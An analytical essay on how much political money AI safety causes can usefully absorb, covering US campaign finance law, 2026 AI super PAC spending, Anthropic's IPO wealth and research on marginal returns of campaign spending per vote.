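# How much money can AI safety politics usefully absorb?

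## The claim that politics can take billions, and the channels the money would use

AI safety politics is the effort to win laws and policies that lower the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, such as the loss of human control over AI systems or their use in building weapons. In the United States, people who work on it support candidates, lobby Congress and state legislatures, and try to change public opinion. They had little money for most of the field's short history, but in the 2026 midterm elections two rival networks of political committees spent tens of millions of dollars, one favoring light regulation of AI and the other stronger safeguards. Then in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public. Many of its founders and employees care about AI safety, and some will want to spend their new wealth on politics. Writers who follow the field disagree about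 how much of that money politics could usefully absorb.

Sophie Kim, an AI policy researcher, argued in a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that mass media and political infrastructure "can absorb billions immediately", because the studios, advertising firms and campaign professionals already exist outside the field. Safety research cannot, she argued, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. For scale, she cited $200–300 million to make and market the film *Barbie*, $1.1 billion for Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, and $10 million for thirty seconds of Super Bowl advertising. Most Americans favor safety rules when pollsters ask, but voters in a spring 2026 Yale poll ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. Kim wanted to use the money to turn that shallow agreement into votes and calls to Congress.

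Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, expected the same wave of money and feared that most of it would be wasted. He agreed that well-spent political money could do a lot of good. But he counted only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington with experienced operatives and an established reputation, and he thought a new group would need time to acquire either. Heavy spending through a few groups also gives opponents an easy target, and he thought they could cancel out a large effort at a fraction of its cost. Even without opponents, he expected diminishing returns. Once politicians have a message that works for them and a reason to stick to it, more money behind that message adds little, and any further gains have to come from winning elections, which is expensive and uncertain. He proposed founding a wide range of new organizations with different politics before the money arrives.

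Part of this disagreement arises because Kim counted vendors, while Leicht counted the organizations that would hire them. An advertising agency will take a $100 million order immediately, but somebody has to decide what the advertisements should say and which legislators to praise, and has to know whether the praise will hurt those legislators. Kim partly concedes this in her essay, where she put the number of people who evaluate AI safety grants at 30 to 60 and called their scarcity a binding constraint on everything else.

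### What it means to absorb money

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a year before the next dollar does too little good to be worth giving. The marginal return is the good done by that next dollar, rather than the average good done by all the dollars so far. A donor's funding bar is the lowest marginal return the donor will accept, which is set by the best other use of the money. A channel is saturated when the marginal return on further spending through it is below that bar.

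The average return can differ greatly from the marginal return. Suppose a campaign for a state AI law starts with a 20 percent chance of success, and donors add money in steps of $10 million.

| Total spent | Chance of success | Gain per $1 million, latest step | Gain per $1 million, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 3 points | 3 points |
| $20 million | 58% | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
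| $30 million | 60% | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |
| $40 million | 60.1% | 0.01 points | 1 point |

If donors require at least half a percentage point per million dollars, the campaign can absorb $20 million. By $40 million, the last $10 million has added only a tenth of a point, but the average return is still 1 point per million, twice the donors' minimum, so someone who looked only at the average might well give more.

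Kim's yardsticks show that campaigns can spend large sums, but not what the extra money achieves. Obama's campaign spent $1.1 billion, but we can't tell from that figure what the last $100 million did for him, let alone what $100 million would do for a cause that most voters rank low. Her claim may still be right, but it needs evidence on the marginal returns from each channel.

The ceiling on useful political giving also depends on what else a donor could fund. A donor with an excellent alternative, such as an underfunded research group, should stop giving to politics sooner than a donor without one, even if they agree on every fact about elections.

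### The legal channels

Federal law sorts political money by who receives it. The limits below are those for one person in 2026.

| Recipient | Most that one person may give | What the recipient may do | Tax deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign (hard money) | $3,500 per election | Run the campaign | None |
| National party committee | $44,300 a year to its main account | Support the party's candidates, in coordination with them | None |
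| Super PAC | No limit | Campaign for or against candidates, but not give to them or coordinate with them | None |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | No limit | Lobby without limit; do election work if that is not its main purpose | None |
| 501(c)(3) nonprofit | No limit | Do research and education and a little lobbying; no campaigning | Yes |

The primary and the general election count separately, so one person may give a candidate $7,000 in total. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give to candidates, parties or super PACs, which excludes AI company employees on work visas. Corporations may not give to federal candidates, but they may fund super PACs and nonprofits. A company can sponsor a committee that collects voluntary contributions from its staff, as Anthropic does, but no employee may give it more than $5,000 a year.

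Under these caps, the amount of hard money a group can give depends on how many donors it has. A donor who gave the maximum to one candidate for each of the roughly 470 House and Senate seats up in 2026 would spend $3.3 million, and even a billionaire could give no more. A thousand engineers could together give $7 million to a single candidate. Anyone with hundreds of millions to spend on politics has to use super PACs and nonprofits for nearly all of it.

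Federal law still caps what a donor can give to a party, as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* explains, but the party may now spend any amount on advertisements it plans with its candidates. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *NRSC v. FEC* that limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates violate the First Amendment. In 2024, those limits were $61,800 to $123,600 for a House candidate and up to $3.7 million for a Senate candidate, according to CBS News. The rules on earmarking also still stand. If a donor gives to a party and directs the money to one candidate, it counts against the donor's limit for that candidate, according to *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these laws.

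The law firm Covington, in *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), expected the ruling to shift power toward the national parties. That seems right, and the ruling makes each dollar given to a party more useful to candidates. But it does not let a rich donor give a party more money, and a donor who cares about AI cannot expect the party to spend the gift on AI.

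Tax law, by contrast, favors giving to charities. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3) saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs $658,750. Since 2026, the first 0.5 percent of income given away, here $25,000, has not been deductible, and each dollar deducted above that saves at most 35 cents. A $1 million gift to a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC is not deductible, so it costs the full amount.

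The gap is wider for people whose wealth is in stock. If they give shares that have risen in value to a charity, nobody pays capital gains tax on the rise. If they give the same shares to a super PAC, the gift counts as a sale and the donor owes the tax. If they give them to a 501(c)(4), the donor gets no deduction but owes no tax on the gain.

Charities are poorly suited to political spending. A 501(c)(3) that chooses the Internal Revenue Service's spending test can spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, however big its budget. Money in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose owner takes the tax deduction up front and picks the recipients later, cannot go to a campaign or a super PAC. Employees who moved shares into these funds to save tax therefore can't use that money for electoral politics.

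### How much money is coming

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). Very little of that cash went to existing stockholders, who were to sell 23.6 million of the 825 million shares in the planned offering, or under 3 percent (Anthropic, 2026). At $83, their shares would have brought in just under $2 billion, and the sellers may have included investors as well as employees.

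The rest of the insiders' stock will reach the market later. After most listings, a lock-up stops insiders from selling for about 180 days, which here would last until the middle of May 2027. In August, *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*, in The Information, cited people familiar with the plans who said the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual. So the largest gifts will probably come too late for most 2027 state legislative sessions, but well before the 2028 presidential primaries.

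The biggest known commitment comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have said they will give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Forbes* estimated early in 2026 that each held just over 1.8 percent of the company. At the listing price, seven such stakes are worth $189 billion, and 80 percent of that is $151 billion. This is on the high side, because the company has issued new shares since the *Forbes* estimate. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, put chief executive Dario Amodei's fortune at $15.5 billion in August. If all seven co-founders had that much, the pledge would be worth $87 billion. The company's more than 2,500 employees also hold stock, and some have made their own pledges.

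None of this money is promised to politics. The founders' pledges are not legally binding and cover every kind of cause, and Amodei said he made his because of the danger of extreme concentrations of wealth. His known gift to election work in this cycle is $1 million to the Public First super PAC, less than 0.01% of his fortune. He gave it before the listing, when his wealth was hard to spend, so it is weak evidence of what he will do next.

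Other large pools of money are off limits to campaigns. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing price, to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The company ruled out using the equity for lobbying or political giving. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of the company behind ChatGPT, held equity that Kim valued at $180 billion, but as a charity it is barred from taking part in elections. A stock market listing by OpenAI would create a second large group of wealthy employees. Their politics may differ from the first group's, since OpenAI's president is among the main funders of the network that opposes most state regulation of AI.

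The autumn fall in AI shares reduced the value of the founders' pledge, on the high estimate, from $203 billion at Anthropic's opening price to $167 billion on December 4. The stock opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Five days later it slipped below its $83 IPO price (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). It had recovered to $91.88 by the close on December 4 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

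Swings of that size hardly matter to the question of capacity. One percent of the pledge at the listing price is about $1.5 billion, and the share price would have to drop by about 95 percent before that one percent fell to what all AI super PACs together spent on the 2026 races for Congress. A collapse is possible. The FTX Future Fund, a major new funder of AI safety work, opened in February 2022 and was gone by November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed. Organizations therefore have good reason not to hire based on money they have yet to receive. Short of such a collapse, the supply of money is unlikely to limit AI safety politics.

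### What the two networks raised and spent in 2026

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants a single, light set of federal AI rules that would override state laws. Its main donors are OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First started some months later to oppose it. Each group has a lead super PAC, one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans, and an affiliated 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to name its donors.

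AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which used a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of it went into primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used FEC records to show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate in New York. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election. That leaves about $18 million for Public First's general election spending and for smaller AI committees.

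Totals for each network are harder to establish. Citation Needed's *Networks*, a page of White's tracker, gives totals from FEC filings as of early July. The networks themselves claim higher totals, as in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by the three super PACs, early July | $75.8 million | $9.2 million | Citation Needed |
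| Spent for or against candidates, early July | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | Citation Needed |
| Total for the whole network | About $100 million at launch | Over $80 million by mid-2026 | Stan; Axios |

Public First's super PACs appear to have spent more than twice what they raised, probably because super PACs report spending on candidates within days but report most of their income only once a quarter. The missing income came largely from the affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. It gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC between April and June alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

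By July, the two networks said they had raised more than $200 million between them, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a similar figure for September, over $180 million from AI companies and a few executives and investors. Well under half of what the networks raised shows up as spending on candidates for Congress. The rest covers issue advertising, lobbying, state races, staff and reserves, and outsiders can see little of how it is divided.

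Anthropic's share of this money is $40 million in two gifts to Public First Action, both for public education and policy work. Anthropic (2026), which announced the second gift on July 21, states that neither may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Many people had expected the first gift, $20 million in February 2026, to pay for campaign advertisements, but an Anthropic spokesperson then told Transformer that the company had barred its use in federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*).

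The restriction is weaker than it seems, because a nonprofit that uses Anthropic's gifts to pay for policy staff and issue advertising can give more of its other donors' money to super PACs. But this works only if it has other donors. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the Public First super PAC a little over $2 million in the second quarter, much less than the two checks from Andreessen and Horowitz.

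Both networks are small compared with American politics as a whole. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counts about $3.2 billion of outside spending in the 2026 general election for Congress and $777 million in the primaries, so the AI super PACs accounted for roughly 2 percent. This supports Kim's case in one respect, since a system that takes in $4 billion every two years has room for another billion. But Leading the Future, the richest group in the field, finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent, and Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network had the money to enter more close races and chose not to, perhaps because it was saving for 2028 or because it judged that its help would hurt the candidates who received it.

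## What an extra dollar does to a vote count

Whether the money that AI super PACs left unspent in 2026 could have changed any results depends on how many votes a dollar buys and how likely those votes are to matter. A donor can combine the two in one formula:

Good done per dollar = value of winning × chance that one vote decides the result ÷ cost per net vote

The value of winning is how much better things would go if the preferred candidate won rather than lost. A net vote improves that candidate's margin by one. Getting a supporter to the polls therefore counts as one net vote, and persuading someone to switch who would have voted for the main opponent counts as two.

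For the middle term, people often look at how close similar elections were in the past. A donor usually knows more than that about the race at hand, and it is better to forecast the margin directly, as a share of all votes, and to describe the uncertainty with a normal distribution (the bell curve). Call its mean μ, its standard deviation σ and the number of voters N. Adding v net votes raises the margin by v/N, which changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than that. When v is small, the chance of this is v/N times the height of the bell curve at a margin of zero. So one vote decides the election with probability

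p = e^(−½(μ/σ)²) ÷ (N × σ × √(2π))

In a toss-up general election for a House seat with 350,000 voters, μ is zero, so the top of the fraction equals 1. With a standard deviation of 7 points, p is 5.7 divided by 350,000, or about 1 in 61,000. If a net vote costs $2,500, a rough guess for television advertising in a close House race, then $1 million buys 400 net votes and raises the chance of winning by about 0.65 percentage points. The increase is smaller in a race with a clear favorite.

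| Expected margin | Favorite's chance of winning | Gain from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0.65 points |
| 6 points | 80% | 0.45 points |
| 12 points | 96% | 0.15 points |

The value of an extra vote also depends on how uncertain the margin is. The standard deviation may be only 3.5 points two weeks before a presidential election, and 10 points long before an obscure state race. Halving the standard deviation from 7 points to 3.5 doubles the value of a vote in a toss-up, but where one side leads by 12 points, it reduces the effect of $1 million on the chance of winning to less than 0.01 percentage points.

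### An estimate for one House primary

Alex Bores announced on October 20, 2025 that he was running for the US House. As a New York state legislator, he had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. His district is so Democratic that the party's primary would decide who won the seat. The same day he announced, a supporter published an estimate of how much donations would help him.

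| Step | Cost of one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 1,000 net votes cost $300,000 and have a 1.6% chance of changing the result | $190,000 |
| Money given early counts double | $95,000 |
| Opponents' reaction cancels 10% of the benefit | $105,000 |

The $300 cost per vote was three times a $100 rule of thumb for primaries that get little media attention, because campaigning in New York is expensive. The supporter admitted to having no good source for the $100, which came partly from figures that campaign experts mention casually.

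The 1.6 percent chance that Bores loses by less than a thousand votes came from a simulation. It gave the front-runner, Micah Lasher, an average of 35 percent of the vote and Bores 25 percent, with wide uncertainty around both. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45 percent of the runs. With an expected turnout of 90,000, a thousand votes is slightly more than one point, which raises the figure to 1.6 percent. A cruder method gives a similar answer. In it, the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, and Bores has a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two, where he is as likely to be second as first. He then loses by less than one point about 1.1 percent of the time.

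The supporter counted early money double because unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look able to win, and a large first fundraising total helps create that impression. For gifts on launch day, the supporter used a factor of 2.5, which lowered the cost to $85,000 per point.

A single vote had about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of deciding either this primary or the toss-up general election above. The primary had a quarter as many voters, which raised the chance, but its several candidates and much less predictable result lowered it by roughly as much. Before the adjustments for timing and opposition, raising the probability of winning by one percentage point cost $190,000 in the primary and $1.5 million in the general election. Nearly all of that gap comes from assuming that a vote cost $300 in the primary and $2,500 in the general election.

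Another writer later rebuilt the model with ranges in place of single figures. The model's structure held up, but the likely cost of a percentage point became much less certain. The supporter had put a 50 percent chance on the cost being between $40,000 and $170,000 for launch-day gifts. The rebuilt model, which used the factor of 2 for early money, gave a range of $36,000 to $380,000.

Nearly all of that width comes from the cost per vote, whose middle range spanned a factor of 10. The next most uncertain input that affects the result much, the value of early money, ran from 1.33 to 3, a factor of 2.25. When independent uncertainties are multiplied, the squares of their widths on a logarithmic scale add, so the largest nearly determines the total. Together these two span a factor of about 11.5. Learning the exact value of early money would narrow that only to a factor of 10, while learning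 the exact cost per vote would narrow it to 2.25.

The discount for opponents' reactions now looks too small. The supporter expected the industry's super PAC to spend around $2 million if it entered the race. Shortly before the June 2026 primary, Tom Smith, a volunteer for Bores, put the super PAC's spending against Bores at $10 million.

By then, Smith thought, donations were helping Bores much less than at the start. A $3,500 donation had gained about 25 votes on launch day, or one for every $140, but would gain only about 4 late in the race, or one for every $875. Smith also thought that 250 votes were enough to raise Bores's chances by a percentage point, fewer than the 625 implied by the launch-day model. At 250 votes per point, a point cost $35,000 at the start and about $220,000 near the end. These are a campaigner's guesses, but they are consistent with the earlier estimate that timing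 matters a great deal. Money that arrives after Anthropic's lock-up ends in 2027 could still be early for the 2028 primaries.

The formula also needs a value for winning. The supporter judged that electing Bores would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000. At $105,000 per percentage point, small gains in the chance of winning that add up to 100 points, the equivalent of one certain victory, cost $10.5 million. Each 1-in-10,000 reduction in risk therefore costs about $5 million. A donor could compare this figure with a funding bar, but it depends on how much one member of Congress can influence AI law and how much the law can reduce the risk. Donors can't determine either from election results.

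### Why large sums need a curve

The supporter's estimate of $105,000 per point described only the next dollar, and the supporter had warned against applying it to larger sums. At that rate, $8.4 million would have raised Bores's chance of winning from an estimated 20 percent to 100 percent, and another million would have raised it above 100 percent. Judging whether politics can absorb billions requires knowing how much later dollars would help.

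Extra votes stop mattering once a candidate is safely ahead, but this effect appears slowly as spending grows. In the toss-up above, at a constant $2,500 per vote, $10 million adds 6.5 percentage points to the chance of winning, with or without accounting for this effect. Even at $50 million, the gain is 29 points, compared with a straight-line estimate of 33.

The price of a vote probably rises much sooner. A campaign first reaches the voters who are easiest to persuade, and later advertisements go to people who have seen the earlier ones or who have already decided. A simple way to represent this is

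Net votes gained = a × ln(1 + spending ÷ k)

The next dollar buys a ÷ (k + spending) votes, where a sets the overall scale and k is the amount of spending at which the next vote costs twice as much as the first. The price of the next vote therefore rises linearly with spending.

The table below assumes that the first vote costs $300 and that k is $1 million, which makes a equal to 3,333. Both figures are illustrative. The last column also assumes that each vote has the same 1.6-in-100,000 chance of deciding the race.

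| Total spent | Net votes so far | Average cost per net vote | Cost of the next net vote | Gain in chance of winning, per further $1 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | n/a | $300 | 5.3 points |
| $1 million | 2,310 | $430 | $600 | 2.7 points |
| $5 million | 5,970 | $840 | $1,800 | 0.9 points |
| $20 million | 10,150 | $1,970 | $6,300 | 0.25 points |

When total spending reaches $20 million, the next vote costs more than three times the average so far. A donor who wants each extra million dollars to add at least one percentage point should stop when the total reaches $4.3 million, and a donor who accepts half a point should stop at $9.7 million. These limits depend heavily on k. If k is $5 million instead of $1 million, the first donor's limit rises from $4.3 million to almost $22 million.

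The total has to include spending by the candidate and everyone else on the same side, because they are all trying to reach the same voters. In the 76 most competitive House races of 2012, candidates and the outside groups behind them spent an average of about $4 million to $5 million per side (Milyo 2013, *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition*). A new AI group in such a race would start near the third row of the table. In 2023 and 2024, the median incumbent in a toss-up House race raised $7.9 million, and at that level the next vote on this curve costs about $2,700. The curve's parameters are invented, so it can't confirm the $2,500 guess for general elections, but it shows how a vote could cost $300 in one race and $2,500 in another.

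Smith disagreed with the idea behind the curve and argued that returns hardly diminish in practice. The district has about a thousand blocks, and volunteers on ordinary street corners won almost as many votes per hour as volunteers on any but the very best corners. Legal caps on donations keep campaigns too poor to run out of productive uses for money. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to volunteers and hard money, not to super PACs.

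### What studies of past elections found

Jacobson's early study, *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, reanalyzed the 1972 and 1974 races and found that challengers' spending affected results much more than incumbents' spending did. But donors like to back strong candidates, and a strong challenger would have done fairly well without the money, so challengers' spending may have mattered less than it appeared to.

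Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, addressed this by studying House elections in which the same two candidates had faced each other before. The candidates' talents and the district were much the same both times, so a change in spending could not simply reflect a better candidate. He estimated that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect earlier studies had found, and concluded that spending has an "extremely small impact" whoever does it. But rematches are unusual contests, and donors may give more the second time because the race looks closer.

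Milyo compared Levitt's estimate with two others and calculated what each would imply for the close House races of 2012. One, by the economist Thomas Stratmann, compared elections within the same districts and adjusted for local advertising prices. The other, by the political scientist Alan Gerber, used differences in candidates' personal wealth, among other things, to isolate the effect of money in Senate races. The last column below converts Milyo's results into 2012 dollars per net vote, assuming two candidates and 200,000 voters.

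| Estimate | Vote share gained from an extra $1 million | Implied cost per net vote |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt | 0.15–0.18 points | $1,400–1,700 |
| Stratmann | 0.60–0.71 points | $350–420 |
| Gerber | 1.1–1.3 points | $190–220 |

Estimates from three careful studies differ by a factor of about eight, almost as wide a spread as in the rebuilt Bores model. So the researcher's choice of method matters about as much as anything a donor could learn about a particular race.

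All three of these models use the logarithm of spending, which builds in diminishing returns, so they can't confirm the consensus Milyo described that returns diminish strongly. Better, though indirect, evidence comes from later studies, which found that incumbents' and challengers' money works equally well at equal levels of spending. That suggests challengers gain more per dollar because they usually spend less and so are on a steeper part of the same curve. *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections* (2011) also reports diminishing returns in state high court races from 1990 to 2004, with returns falling more slowly for challengers than for incumbents.

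Television offers a cleaner test because neighboring counties on opposite sides of a television market boundary have similar voters but see different numbers of political advertisements. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compares such counties in the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012. Advertising had almost no effect on total turnout but shifted votes between the candidates.

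*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) extended the comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. In the border counties, an advantage of 100 broadcasts in the last two months raised a presidential candidate's vote share by 0.02 percentage points. The same advantage added 0.04 points in a Senate race, 0.08 in a House race and 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. The estimated cost of a vote was about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor. Spenkuch and Toniatti had estimated $170 for president, based on 2008 prices.

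These results are the best evidence against sharply diminishing returns. Sides and colleagues found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising, and even there an extra broadcast nearly always gained something. But they measured one side's advantage over the other, and the two sides usually match each other when advertising is heavy. Their data therefore include few cases of one side advertising heavily unopposed, which is what a donor with hundreds of millions of dollars would be considering.

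*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reached a much bleaker conclusion. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, in which a national organization sent canvassers to voters' doors. Their best estimate was that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades 1 voter in 800, which they treated as zero. The most optimistic figure their data allowed was 1 in 175. Assuming it costs $5 to reach each voter, the best estimate implies $4,000 per voter persuaded, or $2,000 per net vote, because each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two.

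Their conclusion conflicts less with the television studies than it seems to. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and canvassing, and they had much less evidence on television. Sides and colleagues also found that moving a presidential candidate from an extreme disadvantage in advertising to an extreme advantage changed the vote by only half a point, which most field experiments are too small to detect. A broadcast can be worth buying anyway because it reaches many people at a low price per person. The $2,500 guess for close House races is still far above every television estimate. It may be too pessimistic, but it is the cost of one more vote in races where both sides have already spent heavily, while the television figures are closer to average costs per vote.

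### Why primaries and little-known candidates differ

In a general election, most voters think a candidate's party is all they need to know. Primary voters can't choose by party, since all the candidates belong to the same one, and they often haven't heard of any of the candidates. The television results fit this explanation. Advertising most helped the candidates voters knew least about, and Sides and colleagues found that it worked mainly by changing people's opinions rather than which party's supporters turned out.

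Crowding is the other possible explanation. Voters in a competitive general election may ignore another leaflet because they have already received so many. Kalla and Broockman doubted this for two reasons. First, most people in their canvassing experiments had no other campaign visit them, yet the visits still had no effect on average. Second, campaigns did persuade voters in hard-fought primaries and ballot measures. For ballot measures, the average effect was 3.2 percentage points among the voters contacted, with a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 5.0. The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but it comes from only seven estimates and its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4.

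This matters for absorptive capacity because it affects where a donor should spend. If crowding were the problem, a donor could look for general elections where nobody else was spending. But if the party label is the problem, money does little in most general elections even when nobody else is spending, and a donor who wants to change results should look to primaries and ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman found some exceptions, mostly where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side had worked hard to identify persuadable voters.

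The most striking recent case is a 2026 Senate primary in Iowa. Zach Wahls led Josh Turek by about 15 points in the polls until a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting Turek, who won by about 25. Smith calculated that the money moved the margin by 75,000 votes, at roughly $130 each, and suggested $200 as a safer figure in case something else had helped Turek. Even $200 may be too low, since Smith attributed nearly the whole swing to the advertising and picked the case because the swing was so large. The figure is also an average over $10 million, and the last million may have won far fewer votes than the first.

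Still, a modest sum is most likely to matter for little-known candidates in low-turnout contests. About 2 percent of open-seat primaries come down to 100 votes or fewer, by Smith's count. The AI networks put most of their candidate spending into primaries in 2026, which fits this evidence.

Super PAC money may be worth less than these figures suggest, because many of them describe spending by candidates. Cox (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, estimated the effects of candidate and super PAC spending separately for House races from 2002 to 2018, using changes in the incomes of out-of-state donors to isolate the effect of money in general elections. At equal levels of spending, super PACs were about a third as effective as candidates in general elections, about three-quarters as effective in Republican primaries, and a tenth as effective in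 Democratic primaries. Cox assumed that votes rise with the square root of spending, so quadrupling the budget halves the return on the next dollar, a gentler decline than the logarithmic curve gives at large sums.

The estimates for primaries are less reliable because Cox could not isolate the effect of money as well there. The figure for Democratic primaries is consistent with anything from zero to about a third. Cox also had little spending to measure. From 2010 to 2018, super PACs spent only about $9 million on all Democratic House primaries with an incumbent running, less than half of what the AI networks spent on one New York candidate in 2026.

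If Cox's ratios are roughly right, the limits on useful spending are low. On the illustrative curve with k at $1 million, a donor who stops when extra spending adds less than one percentage point per million dollars could spend $4.3 million if the money were as effective as the candidate's own. Through a super PAC, that limit falls to about $3 million in a Republican primary. In a Democratic primary, it falls to about $800,000 even if super PACs are a third as effective as candidates. At Cox's central estimate of a tenth, even the first dollar adds less than one point per million.

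## How few races and legislators are decisive

Every two years the parties contest 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate, but few of these races are close. On October 30, 2026, the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, rated 18 House races as toss-ups, according to Political Wire's *A Dozen More House Races Move Toward Democrats* (2026). For the Senate, *8 Senate Races the Forecasters Can’t Agree On* (Arrieta-Kenna, 2026) compared ten forecasters' ratings on election day. All ten favored the same party in 27 of the 35 races but did not all agree on the other eight. In mid-October, Coleman's *Five Senate Rating Changes as Close Battle for Majority Control Rages* had counted only five Senate toss-ups. The eight disputed Senate races and Cook's 18 House toss-ups make up 26 of 470 seats, or less than 6 percent.

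The ratings were also a poor guide to which seats would change hands. If Democrats had won every House race in which Cook favored them, plus all 18 toss-ups, they would have held 240 seats. They won at least 258, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), so they won at least 18 seats where Cook had favored the Republican. A donor who paid for advertising only in the toss-ups would have missed all of these.

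Control of Congress didn't depend on any single race. Democrats won at least 40 more House seats than the 218 needed for a majority. In the Senate, they needed four of the eight doubtful races if the rest went as expected, and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists seven that they won.

Primaries in safe seats offer more openings. In these seats, the dominant party's primary effectively chooses the member, and it is usually open only when the incumbent leaves. In a typical cycle, 35 to 55 House members retire or run for another office, mostly from safe districts. That suggests roughly 30 to 45 such primaries, about twice the number of toss-ups. Some are cheap to enter. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Gober, a lawyer who won the nomination to succeed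 a retiring Texas congressman.

Even fewer races matter to a donor who cares about AI, because most candidates have no record on it. At least three House candidates in 2026 had sponsored major AI bills as state legislators: Alex Bores in New York, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Only Rutinel was in a close race between the parties, and he beat the Republican incumbent. When Bores and Wiener entered their races within two days of each other, the supporter who had published the Bores estimate expected opportunities that good only about once a year.

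Money can't quickly lengthen this list. In 2022, donors worried about pandemics gave generously to Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for the House in Oregon, but he lost badly. One of those donors concluded that having already won a local election matters a lot. It takes years for a candidate to win a local election and build a record of work on AI law.

### What a close race is worth to an AI donor

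The formula for the good done per dollar starts with the value of winning. A party's donors value a seat for its effect on taxes, health care and everything else Congress decides, but a donor who cares only about AI values it for the difference between the two candidates on AI, which is often small. *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (Matt Sledge, The Intercept, 2026) describes general election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation.

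Party donors have also bought the cheapest votes by the time an AI donor starts spending. Advertising for House and Senate races passed $4 billion this cycle, and most of that money goes to the same few close contests. The table below combines the two problems, using the chances of winning from the earlier House examples. A difference of 1 means an AI champion would replace an ordinary member, and 0.1 is a guess at the difference between two ordinary candidates.

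| Race | Gain in chance of winning per $1 million | Difference on AI | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up general election, two ordinary candidates | 0.65 points | 0.1 | 0.065 |
| Toss-up general election, one AI champion | 0.65 points | 1 | 0.65 |
| Open primary, one AI champion, nothing spent yet | 5.3 points | 1 | 5.3 |
| The same primary after $5 million | 0.9 points | 1 | 0.9 |

On these numbers, the first dollar in the primary does about 80 times as much good as a dollar in the ordinary toss-up. After $5 million, another dollar in the primary still does 14 times as much good. But the benefit also depends on the champion's rivals. Stan reported that Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, also campaigned on AI safety, so the difference between them on AI was probably well below 1.

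A donor who thinks one party is much better on AI could reasonably back that party's candidates in every close race. The main AI networks have not done this. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that AI super PACs overall spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans.

### Why AI money stayed out of contested general elections

A few days before the election, Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two main networks had spent about $59 million by then, including $8.5 million on the general election, so 5 percent is about $3 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent its entire share of that supporting one candidate, Senator Darline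 Graham of South Carolina.

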